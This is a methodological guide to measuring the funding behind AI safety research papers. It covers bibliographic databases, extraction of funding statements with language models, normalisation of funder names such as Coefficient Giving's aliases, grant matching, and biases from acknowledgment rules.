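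OpenAlex's *Funders* explains that its list of about 45,000 funders is based on Crossref's register and may omit small ones. A paper that acknowledges only an omitted funder can then look unfunded. OpenAlex also doesn't connect a funder's branches to the parent organisation, so someone who looks up the European Commission may miss papers listed under the European Research Council. For a philanthropy that has changed its name, such as Coefficient Giving or Macroscopic Ventures, a researcher needs to check whether all its names lead to one record or several.

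Direct grant data are most plentiful for large public agencies. Kramer's *Open funding metadata*, on Rogue Scholar, lists the funders that supplied grant records directly to OpenAlex in March 2026. Nearly all were government bodies, and the only two private foundations were Wellcome and the Gates Foundation. OpenAlex has since added many more sources, but a comparison of government and philanthropic funding would still overstate the government share if the database had better records of government grants.

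A case study by OpenAlex's chief operating officer, *The Hakai Institute, as seen by OpenAlex*, shows how much work it can take to trace one small private funder. The Tula Foundation supports coastal research in Canada through the Hakai Institute, and some authors list the institute as an affiliation without acknowledging it as a funder. Because the funder's record was not enough, the search also covered affiliations, datasets, mentions in the full text and the name of the island with the institute's first field station.

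The search produced 1,684 candidates. A language model judged each one, and the author then checked all the exclusions and some of the inclusions by hand. The 170 false matches included papers on a protein called Hakai and papers from universities in the Russian city of Tula. The case study reports a precision of 95%, but 1,514 true matches out of 1,684 is 90%. Recall was also 90%, measured against the institute's own list of publications.

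The same approach should work for a safety philanthropy, but papers found through an affiliation or a mention in the text need a separate label until someone has read them. Either can reveal a connection to an organisation, but neither is a funding acknowledgment.

### Half of machine-learning papers without a funder

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) is the best available example of these problems in AI. The study covers 49,811 papers from major AI conferences and uses a copy of Scopus maintained by a German research consortium. Gnewuch and colleagues planned to include the two leading conferences in each of five fields, but this copy lacked three of the ten: NeurIPS, ECCV (computer vision) and WWW (the Web). They replaced each with the next-ranked conference in its field, so ICLR and ICML represent machine learning.

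The substitution is reasonable for a study of AI in general, but harder to justify for a study of safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers three conferences, including NeurIPS, and the safety papers from NeurIPS can't be replaced with papers from elsewhere. Other copies of Scopus may well include NeurIPS. A researcher should count the papers from each conference and year in their copy before looking at any funding data.

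Gnewuch and colleagues identified company funding from acknowledgments instead of inferring it from authors' employers. They found that companies funded about 10% of the papers and public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. They found no funder for the remaining 40%. In machine learning, 53% of papers appeared to have no funder. They treat the funding data as a lower bound and point out that authors sometimes forget or omit a funder.

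A blank funding field can mean at least three things:

- The paper names a funder, but Scopus did not record it.
- The authors had funding and did not acknowledge it, which is common when an employer paid.
- The work needed no funding beyond the authors' ordinary posts.

The study counts all three as "non-funded", although only the first is a failure of the database. The published figures do not separate them, but two rough calculations give an idea of how much could be missing.

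Scopus had funding information for 78% of the Dutch publications. If it did equally well on funded machine-learning papers, the 47% with a recorded funder would imply that about 60% were funded. About a quarter of the 53% with no recorded funder (13 percentage points) would then be funded papers with missing data. These include some papers that didn't acknowledge their funder, because the Dutch researchers had reported their publications separately from any acknowledgments.

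The second calculation uses AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, as a comparison. There, 73% of papers had a recorded funder. If machine-learning papers are funded just as often, about half of the 53% would be missing data. But ICLR and ICML may attract more authors who work at companies and acknowledge no funder, in which case much less data is missing.

Plausibly, a quarter to a half of the ICLR and ICML papers with blank funding fields name a funder in their text, but this is a guess based on other papers. Reading a random 100 of them would give a much better estimate. If 40 named a funder, the share for all the blank papers would probably be between 30% and 50%.

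The uncertainty also affects trends. Gnewuch and colleagues report that the share of papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suggest that companies were moving away from conferences. A small change in how well Scopus covered acknowledgments could produce a similar fall. Checking a sample of papers from each year would help show whether company funding really fell.

### When a database is enough

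A database is enough on its own if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It contains at least 95% of the papers in the corpus, with no conference or year largely absent.
2. The funder has a record in it, under names that the researcher has identified.
3. The question is roughly how many papers name that funder. Tracing grants, dividing credit among co-funders and counting unfunded papers all need more complete data.
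4. In a hand-checked sample from the corpus, it finds at least 90% of the true links to that funder, and at least 90% of the links it reports are true.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a study that expects small differences between funders should set them higher. The sample must include papers with blank funding fields, or it will miss the most serious errors. For a funder that supports 5% of the corpus, 100 random papers would contain only about five links, too few to test recall. It is better to start from a separate list of papers known to name the funder, such as one from the funder's own website, and count how many of them the database links to that funder.

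If any condition fails, the researcher should read the full text. A count of NSF-funded safety papers in journals might meet all four conditions, but a count of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers that thank Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund probably won't, so full text should be the default for AI safety. Databases are still useful for finding papers outside the corpus and looking up the amount and dates of a grant. They can also suggest funders for papers whose text is unavailable, but those links should be kept separate from links found by reading a paper.

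## Extracting funder names and matching them to grants

Going from a paper's full text to a funder, and if possible to a grant, takes six steps:

1. Convert the PDF to plain text.
2. Find every passage that mentions support, including first-page footnotes and appendices as well as the acknowledgments.
3. Copy out the funders' names and any grant numbers.
4. Label each mention as funding, an affiliation or something else.
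5. Give each funder a standard name.
6. Look for the grant in the funder's records or a public list.

The result of every step is worth saving, especially the sentence each name came from. If a funder later changes its name, the researcher can correct step 5 without rereading thousands of papers.

### From the PDF to the funding statement

PDF files store the positions of characters on a page, so converting them to text can run two columns together, drop a footnote into the middle of a sentence or replace the letter O with a zero. A reader can usually still recognise a misspelt funder, but one wrong digit in a grant number can identify a different grant. For many papers, arXiv also offers the LaTeX source used to produce the PDF, and using it avoids most conversion errors. Researchers should first remove comments hidden in the source, which may name funders that the authors decided to take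 out.

Funding statements are a tiny part of a paper. In *GrantRel*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) labelled each sentence in 50 test papers, and only 101 of the 16,069 sentences concerned funding, or about two per paper. COMET, a project on research metadata, publishes small models that detect funding statements in arXiv papers. One of them, cometadata's *ModernBERT-base Chunk Classifier*, found 350 of the 367 papers with a funding statement in a test set of 597, and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 230. These figures may slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy. According to cometadata's *Qwen3-4B Funding-Statement Cleaning LoRA*, larger language models supplied the correct answers for the test, so a statement that those models overlooked would not count as a miss.

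Locating the funding statement within a paper is harder. The classifier scores passages of up to 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, and the highest-scoring passage contained the statement only about 68% of the time. A simple alternative is to read only the last 8,192 tokens of each paper. cometadata's *ModernBERT-base Span-Head* estimates that this shortcut lowers recall by a few percentage points. The loss is probably larger for machine-learning conference papers, because long appendices often follow the acknowledgments.

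Papers with several funding statements are the hardest to process. The span-head model returns one passage per paper, and it sometimes returns the wrong sentence when each author lists separate grants. When the cleaning model tidies the passage, it occasionally replaces it with a different funding sentence from nearby. Both errors matter for AI safety papers, whose authors often have different fellowships and employers.

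A better method in 2026 is to give a large language model the whole paper and ask it to copy every passage about support, word for word. A text search that ignores spaces and line breaks can then confirm that each passage occurs in the paper. This catches invented or altered quotations but not omissions. To find omitted passages, the researcher can search the full text for words such as "funded", "supported by", "grant", "fellowship", "gift" and "credits", and read any matches that the model did not return.

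### Keyword lists, entity recognition and language models

The simplest way to extract funders is to search for a list of known names. This works well for distinctive names and makes errors easy to trace, but it can't find a funder that is not on the list. Bian and colleagues describe a 2017 competition on biomedical papers that used a list of 107 agencies. The winning systems could not extract NASA, for example, because it was not on the list.

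Named-entity recognition can find new names. A program learns from labelled sentences to identify names and their types. Smirnova and Mayr (2023), in *Embedding Models for Supervised Automatic Extraction and Classification of Named Entities*, trained such programs on acknowledgments with the Flair toolkit. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The best program averaged 0.79 across six types of name. It scored over 0.9 for people's names and grant numbers, which follow more regular patterns than organisations' names.

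*Find the Funding* (Aydin, Tabatabaei and colleagues, 2022) compared several programs on the same articles. Flair was the most precise but missed more than a fifth of the funders. A version of BERT, an early language model, found more of them after extra training on acknowledgments, but it also returned more false names.

Newer language models can return a structured list, with each funder's grant numbers beside its name. COMET trained one for this purpose, and the company FriendliAI hosts the model and its test results. The model has 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

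| Program | Tested on | Precision for funders | Recall for funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford NER (Aydin and colleagues) | 3,943 articles | 74% | 75% |
| Flair (Aydin and colleagues) | The same articles | 86% | 78% |
| BERT with extra training (Aydin and colleagues) | The same articles | 80% | 87% |
| GrantRel (Bian and colleagues) | 350 funding sentences from arXiv | 86% | 86% |
| COMET's language model (FriendliAI) | 300 funding statements from arXiv | 89% | 90% |

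The gap between the last two rows partly reflects different scoring rules. Bian and colleagues accepted a name only if its first and last words were exactly right, while COMET's test accepted near matches. Under a still looser rule, the same COMET outputs score 94% on both measures. The table therefore doesn't establish that language models are much better at copying names. *Funding Sources and Values of NLP Research*, by Raman, Sarin and Wei, compared methods directly, though on only 30 test papers. A prompted language model reached 95% accuracy, beating both text patterns and a trained classifier.

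Nobody appears to have published such a test on AI safety papers, and accuracy can fall in a new field. GrantRel was trained on biomedical papers, and its F1 score for funders dropped from 92% on those to 86% on arXiv papers. Larger current models probably do better than any program in the table, but their ability to follow detailed instructions, such as recording which author each grant supported, is a stronger reason to use them.

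Grant numbers need a separate check because COMET's model missed about one in eight of them in the arXiv test. It also found only 40% of grant titles, which its training did not reward it for finding. That is a serious weakness for philanthropic grants, since a phrase such as "a grant on technical AI safety" may be the only way to identify the grant. The prompt should include an instruction to copy any such description word for word.

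### Funding, affiliation or something else

An organisation's type is not enough to decide whether it funded the paper. When Smirnova and Mayr applied their program to acknowledgments from Web of Science, the name it most often labelled "university" in computer science was the Academy of Finland, which is a research funder. Keeping only the names labelled "funding agency" would have missed it. Their examples also include a university that gave a grant and an insurance company that supplied data but no money.

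The label should therefore describe what the organisation did for this paper. These invented sentences show how it might work:

| Wording | Label |
|---|---|
| "A.B. was supported by a grant from Schmidt Sciences." | Funding, for one author |
| "OpenAI provided model credits." | Funding, in kind |
| "A.B. works at FAR.AI." | Affiliation |
| "We thank staff at the UK AI Security Institute for comments." | Other |
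| "The views are not those of the European Research Council." | Other |
| "A.B. has received funding from Coefficient Giving for unrelated work." | Other |

A keyword search would count all six organisations as funders. The disclaimer in the fifth row often follows a sentence that acknowledges the council's funding, so the paper may still have a link to the council, but it should have only one.

"Supported by FAR.AI" is harder to label, because it could refer to a salary, a grant or computing time. It helps to know whether FAR.AI employs one of the authors. COMET (2026) has published author affiliations for all arXiv papers up to December 2025, so a script can compare them with the extracted funder names. If an organisation appears in both, a person should read the sentence and, if the type of support is still unclear, record it as unclear.

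### Standardising the names

A common way to find spelling variants is to score how similar two names are, character by character. Smirnova and Mayr replaced a name with its standard form if the similarity was above 93 out of 100. This catches small misspellings but can also merge different organisations. "National Science Foundation" and "Binational Science Foundation" score 96 if capitals are ignored. This may be why Smirnova and Mayr's results rank the US–Israel Binational Science Foundation as the second most common funder in oceanography, economics and social science, although it is far smaller than the NSF.

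Dalsgaard and colleagues used a more careful procedure on the funder strings in Web of Science. They first built a reference list of organisations by combining OpenAlex with the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open register that gives each organisation a permanent identifier. The list included alternative names, translations and acronyms. They then processed the strings as follows:

1. Convert each string to lower case and note any acronym in brackets, such as "NSF".
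2. Group strings with an estimated similarity above 0.95. Any match then applies to the whole group.
3. Look for an exact match with a name or alternative name on the reference list.
4. If there is none, look for one name inside another, first at the beginning or end and then anywhere. The shorter name must make up at least half of the longer one.
5. If that fails, compare acronyms.
6. Review by hand any unmatched string that occurs more than 1,000 times.
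7. For unmatched strings that occur 100 to 1,000 times, use an entity-recognition model to pick out the organisation's name, then try steps 3 to 5 again.
8. Compare the remaining strings with every name on the reference list, and accept a similarity above 0.9.

When a string still had several possible matches, Dalsgaard and colleagues chose an organisation in the same country as the first author or, failing that, the last, second or third author. If this didn't settle it, they chose the funder that appeared most often in OpenAlex.

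Only about 4% of the matched strings were exact matches. More than half were matched because one name appeared at the beginning or end of the other, and about a quarter were matched by acronym. These rules can link generic names to the wrong funder. For example, "AI Safety Fund" makes up 14 of the 18 characters in "GTR AI Safety Fund", so step 4 would link the two even if the acknowledgment referred to a different fund.

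Although the procedure covered 72% of all mentions, it did much worse on rare strings than on common ones:

| Occurrences of the string | Distinct strings | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 2,901 | 0.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 24,001 | 20.5% |
| 10 to 100 | 263,449 | 57.9% |
| 1 to 10 | 7,108,735 | 73.5% |

This could undercount papers that thank small AI safety funders. If 60 papers thank one such funder using 15 spellings, each occurring four times, all 15 spellings fall in the bottom row. At that row's average rate, the procedure would find only about 16 of the 60 mentions. The NSF also has rare spellings, but few of its mentions are missed because most authors use a common one. The tie-breaking rule adds to the bias. If an author writes only "SFF" for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, any better-known organisation with the same acronym may get the credit.

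The bottom row also contains garbled strings and strings that combine several organisations, so a small funder with a distinctive name may do better than this, provided it is on the reference list. Aydin and colleagues used a registry of 25,859 funders and found that 15% to 19% of mentions referred to an organisation outside it. Their system could label a funder as missing from the registry, and its F1 score was 85% for listed funders and 53% for unlisted ones.

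A newer matching method has the same weakness. In Crossref's *Matching funders in scholarly metadata*, a search engine retrieves 15 to 20 candidate organisations from ROR for each funder string. The program then discards generic names, checks that the countries agree, and returns no match when the match is uncertain. Staff tested it on 3,505 strings that they had matched by hand. When common strings counted for more, recall was 79% and precision was 98%. When every string counted equally, recall fell to 60% and precision to 94%.

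These losses compound at each step. If a program finds 95% of funding statements, extracts 90% of the funders in them and matches 79% of those, it recovers about 68% of the true links. If it matches only 60%, it recovers about 51%. These are rough estimates because the figures come from tests on different papers. But they suggest that reading the full text with standard tools may be no better than using Web of Science, where Dalsgaard and colleagues found 73% of links.

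A study of AI safety can avoid most of the matching losses because it needs to recognise far fewer funders. A researcher can write a table of their names by hand, including former names, abbreviations and the organisations that make payments for them. If the table covered every spelling, the same calculation would give about 86%. It is best to write the table before counting anything, because otherwise a researcher may search hardest for extra names of the funders whose counts look surprisingly low. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which compares research funders by the topics in their grants, took a similar precaution by completing its table of alternative topic names before anyone read the results for the US funders.

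New strings will still turn up. To match them to funders, it is safer to give a language model the whole sentence and a short list of candidates, including "none of these", and have a person approve each new string. In Dalsgaard and colleagues' early experiments, language models confidently merged distinct organisations, and such errors are likely when a little-known funder's name resembles a famous one. Each string needs approval only once, so this takes much less work than checking every paper.

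### The names of Coefficient Giving

Comparing spellings is not enough to match funder names, because a funder can change its name completely. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Older papers may call it the Open Philanthropy Project, and later ones Open Philanthropy. It took its current name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*), and a spelling comparison would not connect that name to Open Philanthropy.

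A paper's date doesn't determine which name its authors use. Of the 2026 papers discussed earlier, *InT* thanks Open Philanthropy, while the paper on sycophancy and alignment tuning thanks Coefficient Giving. If two co-authors use different names in the same paper, a program without a table of aliases will count two funders.

Researchers may also acknowledge a grant under the name of the organisation that paid it. Coefficient Giving tells grantees in its FAQ that it typically recommends grants and another organisation pays them. The payer may be the Good Ventures Foundation, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund or another affiliate. It may also be the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or National Philanthropic Trust, two charities where Coefficient has donor-advised funds. A professor who applied to Coefficient can therefore receive an award letter from an organisation with a different name,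 and may copy that name into the acknowledgment.

| Name in the acknowledgment | Standard funder | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy Project, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving | Count once if several appear |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Coefficient Giving Action Fund | Coefficient Giving | Keep the name of the payer |
| Good Ventures, Good Ventures Foundation | Good Ventures | Add Coefficient if a grant record shows that it recommended the grant |
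| Silicon Valley Community Foundation, National Philanthropic Trust | Unknown donor | Look for a matching grant from Coefficient or another donor |

The last row needs the most caution because both charities also hold funds for other donors. In its answers to grantees, Coefficient says the Silicon Valley Community Foundation makes grants "in this area" only at Coefficient's recommendation, but it doesn't define the area. For a safety paper, Coefficient is a good guess but not a certain match.

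Good Ventures should have its own row because an acknowledgment of Coefficient in 2026 doesn't show that the money came from Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient used to work mainly with Good Ventures, but its press release on the new name describes a move to several major donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A study needs three columns to record who advised on a grant, who paid it and whose wealth it came from.

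### Finding the grant

If a paper gives a grant number, the researcher should look it up in the funder's records and check that the recipient matches the paper. The number alone may not identify the funder, because different agencies use overlapping formats. For this reason, *awardgetter*, a free program on PyPI that guesses the funder from a grant number, returns every plausible answer.

Knowing the grant allows more useful comparisons than knowing only the funder. Mugabushaka (2020) explains in *Linking Publications to Funding at Project Level* that a large funder runs programmes with different aims and conditions, and a total for the whole organisation hides these differences. Mugabushaka used EU grantees' own reports to assemble a dataset of about 245,000 publications with DOIs. Such reports link papers directly to grants, but often leave out papers that appear after a grant ends.

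No comparable public dataset seems to exist for the philanthropies that fund AI safety. Coefficient, for example, tracks most grants through phone calls and direct requests for information. Researchers therefore have to match public lists of grants to papers by recipient, date and topic.

Manifund's Trace is probably the broadest list of grants. When *Announcing Trace* appeared, the database covered over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003. Anyone can download it or suggest corrections. Where a figure isn't public, Trace gives a rough estimate and labels it. Other lists include the Donations List, OpenBook and the EA Grants Database. Agreement between lists is weak confirmation, because Trace takes much of its data automatically from funders' own pages and other lists may do the same.

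The **recipient** is the most useful clue. A grant to a professor usually goes through the university, so the search should include both names. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) deals with a similar problem in UK funding records that share no identifier. It compares investigators' surnames, organisations and titles, then adjusts the score for the type and amount of funding. For a student or an independent researcher, the recipient may be an intermediary, and the list may not include the smaller award that the intermediary gave the author.

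**Dates.** Coefficient's grantees can't spend a grant before its effective date, normally the day the last party signed the agreement. A paper that was public by then can't have depended on money from that grant. The end date is less useful because Coefficient can extend a grant, some grants have no end date, and papers often appear long after the work. Accepting papers for up to three years after the listed end is reasonable, though any limit is somewhat arbitrary. If a list gives only an award date, the researcher should allow for an error of a few months in the start date.

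A specific description of a grant's topic can distinguish it from another grant, but many descriptions are too short or general. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* notes that the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative publish one sentence per grant and no abstract. A description such as "to support AI safety research" fits every paper in the corpus. It is better to use the recipient and dates to rule grants out, and the topic only to rank those that remain.

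Even when only one candidate grant remains, it may be the wrong match, because grant lists are incomplete and Coefficient's own database omits some large awards. The final record should therefore use one of four labels: confirmed by a grant number or by the grantee, one candidate, several candidates, or no candidate. The lists don't contain enough information to support an exact percentage.

### Two grants to one professor

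Suppose a professor has two grants from Coefficient Giving. In February 2026, she and two students post a paper on monitoring AI agents. The acknowledgment thanks Coefficient Giving and gives no grant number. A public list contains these invented entries:

| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Her university | Her university |
| Purpose | Research on adversarial robustness | AI safety research |
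| Amount | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Dates | January 2024 to December 2026 | March 2025 to February 2028 |

The authors name Coefficient as the funder, but it is uncertain which grant supported the paper. Both candidate grants went to the right university and were active when the paper appeared. The topic slightly favours Grant B, but only because its description is broad enough to cover almost anything the researcher writes. Grant A may have paid a student who worked on robustness for most of the year and on this paper for a month. The record should link the paper to Coefficient and list both grants as candidates.

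Picking the grant that seems more likely for each paper would distort any comparison of the grants. Suppose nine of her papers acknowledge Coefficient. Three came out before March 2025, when only Grant A was active, and six came out while both grants were active. Grant A then supported between three and nine of the papers, and Grant B between zero and six. The totals can add up to more than nine because both grants may have supported the same paper.

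If a researcher assigned all six uncertain papers to Grant B, Grant B would appear to have cost $200,000 per paper, the same as Grant A with its three. If all six belonged to Grant A instead, Grant A would have cost about $67,000 per paper and Grant B would have produced no papers so far. The list of grants doesn't show which grant funded the six papers. The professor probably knows, so it is worth emailing her about a small number of important papers.

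## Funding that authors leave out and grants they list too freely

Even reading every acknowledgment perfectly would give a wrong count, because authors leave out some funders and name others that contributed little or nothing. How often they do this probably depends in part on what their funders and conferences ask for. Some funders prescribe a sentence with a grant number, while the largest philanthropy in AI safety does not mind going unmentioned.

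### What funders ask for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) prescribes the wording for acknowledging its grants. Nevada EPSCoR's *NSF Acknowledgement and Disclaimer 2026* (2026), a set of instructions for researchers on an NSF-funded project, gives the standard sentence, which says the material is "based upon work supported by the National Science Foundation under Grant No.", followed by the number. Authors write "supported in part" if NSF paid for only some of the work. The rule also covers websites and news interviews, so a blog post about the project should name the grant too.

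NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* amended the agency's guide for grantees in January 2026. FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026), a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, reported that a draft of a fuller revision was open for comment until 24 August. The January changes apply only to awards made after they took effect, so researchers should check the rules in force when NSF made the award.

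The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the AI Security Institute, also requires grantees to acknowledge it. Under its *Grant Funding Agreement* for the Alignment Project, they must do so in any materials that refer to the funded work, but they don't have to give a grant number. DSIT can suspend a grant or demand the money back for a breach it considers material, though one missing line in a paper is unlikely to count. Grantees also consent to DSIT publicising the grant.

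Coefficient Giving lets grantees decide whether to acknowledge its funding. In its FAQ for institutions, it says they are welcome to list it according to their field's norms, but "if you would rather leave it out, that's fine too". It also prefers that grantees not discuss a grant publicly until it has paid them, so an early preprint might omit a funder that the camera-ready version names.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) processes some grants through a company, Survival and Flourishing .Com. The company's template letter, *Grant Funding Award*, has five terms, which cover use of the money, reports, liability, reassignment and governing law. None mentions acknowledgments or publicity.

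### Authors who name a different body

Authors may also follow a funder's rule and still name an organisation the researcher isn't looking for. The UK AI Security Institute had the final decision on one set of grants of up to £200,000, but did not pay them. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), published under the institute's former name, the UK AI Safety Institute, explains that the national funding body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), would pay under its own standard terms. Two parts of UKRI ran the peer review. An overseas partner would receive its share from the lead organisation in the UK, so it might know only that organisation as the source of the money.

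Funding from the Alignment Project is harder to trace because the programme pools money from many organisations. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers, including government bodies in three countries. DSIT's agreement covers only the projects that DSIT pays for, and the other backers may set different terms. An acknowledgment that thanks only "the Alignment Project" therefore doesn't identify which backers funded the work.

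The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because it recommends grants that donors then make. It publishes a list with the donor, the organisation and the receiving charity for each grant. In 2026 it recommended $19,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $1 million from Dustin Moskovitz for a group called Dovetail, with the charity Anti Entropy receiving the money. A study that treated every SFF grant as Tallinn's money would misattribute about 98% of this one.

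| Programme | Who chooses | Who pays | Other names a paper might use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AI Security Institute | UKRI | EPSRC or Innovate UK (the two parts of UKRI), or the lead organisation |
| Alignment Project, DSIT's share | A review committee | DSIT | AI Security Institute, or the Alignment Project |
| SFF's 2026 main round | Independent assessors | Tallinn and Moskovitz | SFF, the receiving charity, or Silicon Valley Community Foundation |

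A paper that thanks only the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the last name in the table, could have had support from either SFF or Coefficient, because both keep donor-advised funds there.

Nearly all of SFF's 2026 grants give general support to an organisation or one of its projects. A stricter acknowledgment rule wouldn't do much to link these grants to particular papers, because the organisation may never have divided the money by paper.

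### Private and anonymous grants

Some philanthropic grants never appear on a public list. In November 2021, EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, made public reports of its grants explicitly optional. It told individuals and new organisations that opting out would very rarely affect their chances of funding, and warned established organisations that it might slightly reduce theirs. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, the fund had already made anonymous grants in that round and could refer applicants to private donors who didn't need to publish anything.

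Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Over that period, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for no public report. They account for about 12% of the money and, if each had one grant, 16% of the grants. In the fund's next report, *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) counted 13 such grantees, who received about $530,000 in total.

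A grantee can thank a fund in a paper even if the grant was kept off the fund's public list. The paper may then be the only public evidence that the grant exists, so the lack of a matching grant on the list is no reason to discard the link between the paper and the fund.

Grant reports sometimes name co-funders that a paper might not. One of the reports by Bergal and colleagues describes a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic agenda. The grant covered half of a two-year stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, paid the other half. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the money in 2022 for the fund that made the grant, so authors could correctly thank the fund without mentioning its largest known donor.

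Public grant records can also lack detail. In September 2016, Open Philanthropy stopped writing in depth about most grants. Even before then, it sometimes published very little, for example because a grantee was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy wanted to share. A short description is therefore weak evidence that a grant was small or unimportant.

### What conferences ask for

Conference rules can require authors to name a funder that doesn't ask to be named. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors to answer two questions in the camera-ready version of an accepted paper. The first is whether any author received third-party support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including support for staff, data, computing hardware, cloud services and programming. The second is whether any author had other financial relationships in the same period that people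 might think influenced the paper, such as a part-time job, an honorarium or donated hardware.

A Coefficient grantee with a paper at NeurIPS should therefore name Coefficient if the grant supported the work. The freedom to leave it out matters more for forum posts, institutes' reports and other work where no venue requires authors to disclose funding. It may also matter for preprints of NeurIPS papers, because NeurIPS asks for the disclosure only in its own final version.

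For a paper submitted in May 2026, NeurIPS's 36-month window opens in May 2023. If a grant paid in 2022 for a dataset used in the paper, the authors could answer the question correctly without listing that grant. NeurIPS has used this window since at least its 2020 statement.

Financial disclosures can add false funders to a count. An author might list a lecture fee from a charity that gave nothing towards the paper, and a program that copies every organisation in the disclosure would count the charity as a funder. Funding for the paper and other payments to its authors need different labels, even if they appear in the same paragraph.

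ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, asked for more in 2023. Authors had to list all outside support for the paper, including data and processing capacity, and give the grant number where one existed. They also had to describe what each funder did in five parts of the work:

- designing and conducting the study
- collecting or providing access to data
- analysing and interpreting the data
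- preparing, reviewing or approving the manuscript
- deciding to submit it

FAccT modelled these rules on those of journals in medicine and other fields. In one of its sample statements, a company's legal department reviewed and approved the paper. That detail is useful to a reader looking for influence, and an ordinary list of funders would not include it.

FAccT assumed that authors' employers supported the paper and did not require authors to list them as funders. Authors with no outside funding could declare "no additional sources of funding". This statement is much more informative than a missing acknowledgment, but a paper from an AI company could include it and still have cost the company a great deal.

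Neither conference's rules include any check on the answers or a penalty for a wrong one. Organisers could easily notice a paper with no disclosure, but to notice that one funder is missing from a list of four, they would need to know the authors' grants, some of which may be private. It is safer to assume that a disclosure rule raises the acknowledgment rate without ensuring full compliance.

A study that also covers ICML, ICLR or preprints should look up the funding disclosure rule for each venue and year before comparing them. Otherwise, a difference in disclosure rules could look like a difference in who funds the papers.

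### Equal funding, unequal counts

Funders that support the same number of papers can look unequal if their acknowledgment rules differ. In a hypothetical example, Funder A and Funder B have each supported 200 papers. Funder A requires a sentence with a grant number, and 90% of the papers it supported name it. Funder B lets authors choose whether to acknowledge it, and 60% of the papers it supported name it. Counting acknowledgments would credit Funder A with 180 papers and Funder B with 120.

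| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers supported | 200 | 200 |
| Share that name the funder | 90% | 60% |
| Papers found | 180 | 120 |
| Share of all papers found | 60% | 40% |
| Grants paid | $20 million | $20 million |
| Apparent cost per paper | $111,000 | $167,000 |

Funder A seems to have supported 50% more papers than Funder B. Its papers also look much cheaper, although the true cost per paper is $100,000 for both. Even with 20,000 papers per funder, the shares would still be 60% and 40%, and the larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

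The bias can also create false trends. If Funder B adopted Funder A's rule and its acknowledgment rate rose to 90%, its count would rise from 120 to 180 with no additional papers. Researchers who see a sudden rise should check whether the funder changed its grant letter that year, or whether more of its grantees began publishing at a conference with a disclosure rule.

Dividing each count by the funder's acknowledgment rate corrects the error, since 180 ÷ 0.9 and 120 ÷ 0.6 are both 200. But researchers seldom know the rate precisely. If they knew only that Funder B's rate lay between 50% and 70%, the corrected figure could be anything from 171 to 240, and they couldn't tell which funder had supported more papers.

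Databases can add a similar bias. Mugabushaka points out that the UK research councils use Researchfish, one of Web of Science's sources. A council can receive credit for papers whose authors never mentioned it, while a philanthropy outside that system gets credit only when a paper acknowledges it. When comparing funders, it is better to use only funding links from the papers' text, even though this discards some correct ones.

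### Grants that authors list too freely

Authors also name funders that did not support the paper. Rigby, quoted by Mugabushaka, suggests that status may be one motive, since authors may leave out low-status funders and credit prestigious ones. If this happens in AI safety, a well-known fellowship would be credited with too many papers and a small regranter with too few. Mugabushaka presents this as a risk and doesn't report how often it happens.

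Grantees also have a practical reason to name a grant: most funders want to know what their money produced. DSIT's agreement requires monthly performance reports and lets the department suspend payment if it considers progress unsatisfactory. A researcher whose main project is going slowly might be tempted to acknowledge the grant in a paper that was nearly finished when the money arrived. Coefficient's grantees probably feel less of this pressure, since Coefficient mostly follows their progress through calls and doesn't need papers to name it.

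Short grants make it hard to decide what counts as support. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly. A paper from such a project may build on two years of earlier work with other funding. Several grants often contribute to the same line of research, at the same time or one after another. Mugabushaka calls the assumption that each project yields its own distinct set of results the "project fallacy".

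A link between a paper and a funder is false only if the grant contributed nothing. If a grant paid one author's salary for the last month of a project, the funder did support the paper, and a count of links should include it. Authors can use NSF's phrase "supported in part" whether a grant covered 5% of the cost or 95%, so the phrase doesn't show how much the grant mattered.

False links can hide omissions. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 papers name Funder A although its money didn't contribute to them. The count for Funder A rises from 180 to 200, which matches the true total, but the list now has 20 wrong papers in place of the 20 missing ones. Anyone who used it to judge the quality of Funder A's papers would be reading some of the wrong ones.

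With both errors, the correction becomes:

papers supported = papers that name the funder × share of those links that are true ÷ share of supported papers that name the funder

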